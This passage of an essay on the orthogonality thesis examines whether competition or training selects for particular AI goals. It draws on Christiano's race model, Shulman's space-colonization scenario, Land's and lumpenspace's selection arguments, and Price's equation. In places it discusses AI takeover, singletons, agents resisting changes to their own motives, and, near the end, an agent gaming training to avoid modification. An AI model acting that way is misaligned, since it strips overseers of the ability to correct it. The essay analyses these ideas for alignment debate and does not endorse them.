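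Other critics doubt that limited agents have goals separate from their beliefs at all. The formula for expected utility keeps the utility function U apart from the beliefs P, but no limited agent can compute it exactly in a complicated world. They say that real minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that stay the same. People who think hard about ethics, for example, often change what they value. The worm experiments somewhat support this view, since the reward that served the designer best depended on how well the bird could plan, see and remember.

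Strong orthogonality requires only that some efficient design keeps its goal separate from the means, so human minds that mix the two don't refute it. AlphaZero's training kept the goal of winning separate from everything the program learned about how to win. The criticism is stronger against the claim that any system people train will have a clear and lasting goal.

The critics also argue that an agent has to reinterpret its goal as its picture of the world changes. The concept of a paperclip belongs to a picture of the world as solid everyday objects. Quantum field theory has no paperclips among its basic parts, so an agent that adopts it must decide which arrangements of the fields count as paperclips. One commenter on the Arbital entry asked whether a paperclip maximizer might interpret the word more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

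The hoarder faces the same problem, since it has to decide whether dark matter is a resource and whether matter held by a copy of itself counts as its own. People often manage such changes without trouble. For example, they still wanted water after chemists discovered what it was made of. Arbital calls such repairs "rescuing the utility function", but nobody has a general method that settles every case. A paperclip maximizer might therefore end up making something its designers wouldn't call a paperclip, though it could still be as good as a hoarder at getting the iron.

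## Competition, selection and the orthogonality thesis

If Yudkowsky's reply is sound, it removes one argument against the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't prove the thesis. Someone could agree that a paperclip maximizer would gather iron as cleverly as a hoarder and still deny that such an agent could last, perhaps because any mind able to build interstellar probes would examine its goal and drop it. The main Arbital entry has a different argument against that objection. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to give up its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

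According to the objection from competition, if hoarders have a large enough advantage for long enough, the other agents disappear, even if no agent changes its mind. Notes at the end of the Arbital entry define "pragmatic inevitability" as the claim that almost every feasible way of building an AI leads to one particular goal. Yudkowsky concedes that hoarders might have a slight advantage, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how slight it is.

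### How small "almost" has to be

Arbital let readers vote on how likely a claim was, and by December 2015 some of them, including Yudkowsky, had put orthogonality at 99%. Christiano (2015) thought this far too high, even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency instead of Yudkowsky's 95%. He found only one argument robust, and it concerns agents with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how efficient a limited agent could be. He also thought his own stricter standard, an efficiency gap that shrinks towards nothing, was good discipline, because people can easily persuade themselves that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001%.

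Yudkowsky then asked whether an agent with human values and 95% efficiency would really be at a disadvantage in taking over the world or colonizing other galaxies. Christiano called the loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and gave a toy model. Two projects race, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck makes each project's productivity vary by about a factor of two. More exactly, productivity is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of ln 2. One project also has a 5% handicap. The difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98, so

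P(the handicapped project wins) = Φ(ln 0.95 / 0.98) ≈ Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.479

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Christiano rounded this to 48%.

He added that the handicap would matter more with less luck, more competitors, or enough time for the luck to average out. The same formula, adapted to each case, shows how much more:

| Race | Chance without the handicap | Chance with it |
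|---|---|---|
| Christiano's model | 50% | 47.9% |
| Luck varies by about 10% instead of a factor of two | 50% | 35% |
| Ten projects, one of them handicapped | 10% | 8.9% |
| 100 rounds of fresh luck, with gains multiplying | 50% | 30% |
| 1,000 rounds of fresh luck, with gains multiplying | 50% | 5% |

Christiano guessed that the overall cost would be tenths of a percent, and hoped that even slight coordination between projects could avoid it.

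The last two rows show what happens when an agent loses resources repeatedly. Suppose two agents own the same amount, and one loses 5% of it at the start. If both then double their holdings 100 times, that agent still has 95% as much as the other. But if the 5% comes off its growth rate instead, it doubles only 95 times while the other doubles 100 times, and it ends up with 1/32 as much. If the growth rates differed by the 0.6% saving in the invented example of the 1,000-unit plan, the paperclip maximizer would double 99.4 times and end up with about a third less.

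Extra thinking slows growth this much only if thinking is what limits growth. An agent that is waiting for a furnace to heat up can check its plans without slowing its growth. Doubling also can't continue indefinitely. A kilogram that doubled 100 times would weigh more than half as much as the Sun. Once an agent has used up its own solar system, it has to travel to get more matter, and the speed of its probes then matters most.

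### A trillionth slower

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they arrive. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within reach and only then start creating happy lives.

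Their probes would need to carry instructions for that last stage, but every probe already needs an AI, star charts and a huge engineering library. Shulman estimated that the instructions might add one part in a billion to the data. The rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data storage, so the slowdown might be only about a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make much more difference.

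The argument depends on the race having an end. If unclaimed galaxies went on forever in every direction, even a trillionth would eventually be too much, and the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than nearby ones, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years.

It also depends on the probes keeping their goal. Among living things, mutation would eventually produce Eudaimonians that no longer pursued happiness and only spread. Computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so Shulman expected significant mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth.

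Commenters questioned other parts of the case. One said that putting off the happy lives for so long would take great foresight and self-control, though another pointed out that programming a patient probe is a different problem from finding a patient person. A third doubted that the Eudaimonians could defend what they had settled. If they couldn't, they would have to spend everything on weapons. Shulman replied that the distances between stars greatly help defenders, and that a threatened civilization could at least use up its resources quickly on what it valued.

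A paperclip maximizer would do at least as well as the Eudaimonians in this race, since instructions for making paperclips should be shorter than instructions for making happy lives.

### Locusts are not hoarders

The trillionth counts only the resources used to carry the instructions. Locusts might also do things the others would refuse to, such as take whole solar systems apart to make their rockets slightly faster. The economist Robin Hanson calls this burning the cosmic commons. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do it too in the early stages, when they would gain more than they lost, and stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out.

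The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. His July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's name for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Carlsmith says this could fail if a locust reaches a new galaxy and burns it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Over 10 billion light-years, a 1% lead is 100 million light-years. A paperclip maximizer would burn a galaxy only if it expected to gain more than a galaxy's worth of matter. It could also agree with the Eudaimonians that neither side would waste galaxies this way, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn galaxies.

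How much locusts would gain depends on the physics of space travel and on whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to invade. One reader of the talk estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

Unlike a locust, the hoarder on Yudkowsky's page wants to keep what it acquires, so it would be just as reluctant as a paperclip maximizer to burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed. If locusts win, they win because they want to spread and don't care what they have left at the end. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake would then lose to them, as a paperclip maximizer would.

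Christiano's worry about systems that simply want to expand is harder to answer. He imagined a powerful agent with many internal processes. Some of these are better at multiplying than at doing the agent's work, and an agent with a particular goal has to keep suppressing them. An agent that only wants more influence might save some of that effort and let its own character change under competitive pressure. Carlsmith lists a similar saving for agents that don't mind if their successors have different values.

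If preserving a goal takes extra effort, the agent has to make that effort all the time, so the disadvantage could compound, as a lower growth rate would. Error correction helps only partly. It can keep a stored instruction intact, but a mind that learns is supposed to change, and comparing copies wouldn't show whether the changes had affected what it wants. However, Christiano allowed that an agent might have to control its internal processes to be competent at all, in which case the expansionist would need to make most of that effort too. If most goals are especially hard to keep, strong orthogonality is false by Arbital's definition, under which any special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal is evidence against the thesis.

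### Land and the drive to self-improvement

The philosopher Nick Land argues that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that aims at anything else. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes part of Land's case in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land holds that the only real purposes are self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and the other drives that Omohundro described. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value," he writes. Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so on this view love and justice began as means to survival and reproduction and grew into ends.

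Pollack prefers human purposes to Land's, but he thinks this may well be historically true. It fits what Samuelson and Swinkels found about hunger, which is useful to people because they can't work out how each meal will affect their descendants. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about superintelligent machines. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird did better with an additional want only when it couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach a worm.

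Land also points out that large brains were absent for most of the history of life, which he takes as evidence that nature can't make a powerful mind serve a fixed purpose. A commenter on LessWrong offered a simpler explanation, that brains use a lot of energy and a bigger one may be of little use to an animal that can't learn from others of its kind.

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace developed Land's argument in a LessWrong post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind. But among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete, lumpenspace expects an advantage for those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding more of the world.

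lumpenspace also accepts Yudkowsky's point that an agent can do science or gather computing power without wanting either for its own sake. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, says the same of play and anger: a sufficiently strategic AI could work out when to behave in these ways, which shouldn't be harder than working out quantum mechanics. But lumpenspace replies that this "does not settle the selection question". An agent also has to keep its motivation intact as it rethinks its goal, revises its picture of the world and meets things it never expected.

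### The price of wanting paperclips

To conquer the universe for paperclips, lumpenspace argues, an agent must do five things:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win
- keep the idea of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes
- go on wanting paperclips after it discovers that the goal was an accident of its training
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
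- defend its future against rivals that aim directly at power

The second is the main source of what lumpenspace calls a compute penalty. Under ruthless competition, an agent that has to keep translating its goal into new concepts might lose to one that doesn't.

The first and last tasks are the same for every agent. An agent that wants to be more intelligent also has a translation problem, because it has to decide what counts as more intelligent. One commenter observed that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endless directions in which to extend mathematics. The paperclip maximizer, for its part, can put off most of its translating. While it is building probes, it needs to know only that matter will be useful for paperclips, and it can settle the exact definition of a paperclip when it starts making them.

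An agent that resists changes to its motives is handicapped only if those changes would help it win. The dispute is about whether they would, so lumpenspace can't use this task as independent evidence.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a new picture of the world changes an agent's goals. One noted that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. lumpenspace answered that a university course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. Another commenter supported lumpenspace's side with a better example, pointing out that people who gain or lose a belief in God sometimes change their goals a great deal.

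In other replies, several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone could design, and that competition obviously makes some goals more common than others. This is right about the thesis, but it doesn't refute the selection argument as a claim about the future. Another reader said that nobody thinks an agent can keep its goal without effort, since the difficulty of keeping a goal stable is one of the main reasons people expect AI alignment to be hard.

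Selection might not favour intelligence either. One commenter argued that because thinking uses energy, the most competitive agent often isn't the smartest when the energy supply is fixed. Land's reasoning could then lead to locusts just clever enough to copy themselves and spread. Two others replied that intelligence is worth the energy it uses, as it has been for humans, who use more energy than ants but can do far more. lumpenspace added that an intelligent agent needs to be able to think hard when it helps, but doesn't have to do so constantly.

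### An agent with no rivals

A paperclip maximizer wouldn't have to survive endless competition if it won early and prevented any rival from appearing. Writers on AI call a single agent with this much control a singleton. lumpenspace regards this possibility as the strongest objection, and replies that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict.

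But Yudkowsky's argument applies here too. A singleton that needs intelligence to protect its paperclips has a good reason to become more intelligent, even if it doesn't want intelligence for its own sake. lumpenspace's reply shows that a singleton needs to be intelligent, but it doesn't restrict the singleton's terminal goal.

In the comments, lumpenspace argued that powers that dominated their own worlds, such as Rome and the British Empire, did not escape selection, and that a singleton that stopped improving would not either. But these empires are poor models for a singleton, because they had rivals abroad and their officials and subjects had goals of their own, while a singleton could consist of copies with the same goal. Another commenter thought becoming a singleton might not be very hard, since the largest organized powers seem to have controlled a growing share of Earth's resources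 over time.

lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against the post:

| Finding | What it would test |
|---|---|
| More capable models keep their exact training goals as their picture of the world changes | Whether goals drift |
| Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with | Whether goals drift |
| Reflection doesn't usually unsettle narrow goals | Whether goals drift |
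| Agents that aim at intelligence often lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments | Which goals win |
| A singleton fixes a simple goal in place before selection can act | Whether competition lasts |

Only the fourth tests the selection argument directly. It would be a fair test of Yudkowsky's reply only if the narrow agents were equally good planners and understood what intelligence could do for their goals.

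### Training as a selection filter

Training an AI is also a kind of selection, because it strengthens whatever goes with a high score. An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection makes clear what selection can and can't detect. For a trait z in a population whose members leave w successors each,

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The bars mark averages, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers changes between a parent and its successors, such as the mutations that Shulman hoped to prevent.

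Let z be 1 for an agent that wants resources for their own sake and 0 for an agent that wants them as a means. If both kinds leave equally many successors, the covariance between z and the number of successors is zero, and selection can't favour either kind. A slight advantage matters only over many generations. If half the agents have z = 1 and leave 0.6% more successors than the rest, their share rises by only about 0.15 percentage points in the first generation, but it reaches 99% after about 770 generations if nothing else changes.

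A trait can also spread without being useful if it occurs together with a useful one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation to track traits that spread during a language model's post-training although the reward doesn't target them. Hoarding could become common this way even if Yudkowsky is right that it gives no advantage.

Other work examines when training favours a single general goal over many separate habits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In this model, more varied training favours the reasoning because it works in every task. With enough variety, the reasoning becomes dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start, although rarer reasoning needs more variety.

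The model gives some support to the idea that selection favours goals that are useful everywhere. But an agent that wanted paperclips would also reason about how to get reward if it knew that its trainers would change it after a low score. Selecting for this reasoning would therefore keep both that agent and one that wanted reward for its own sake.
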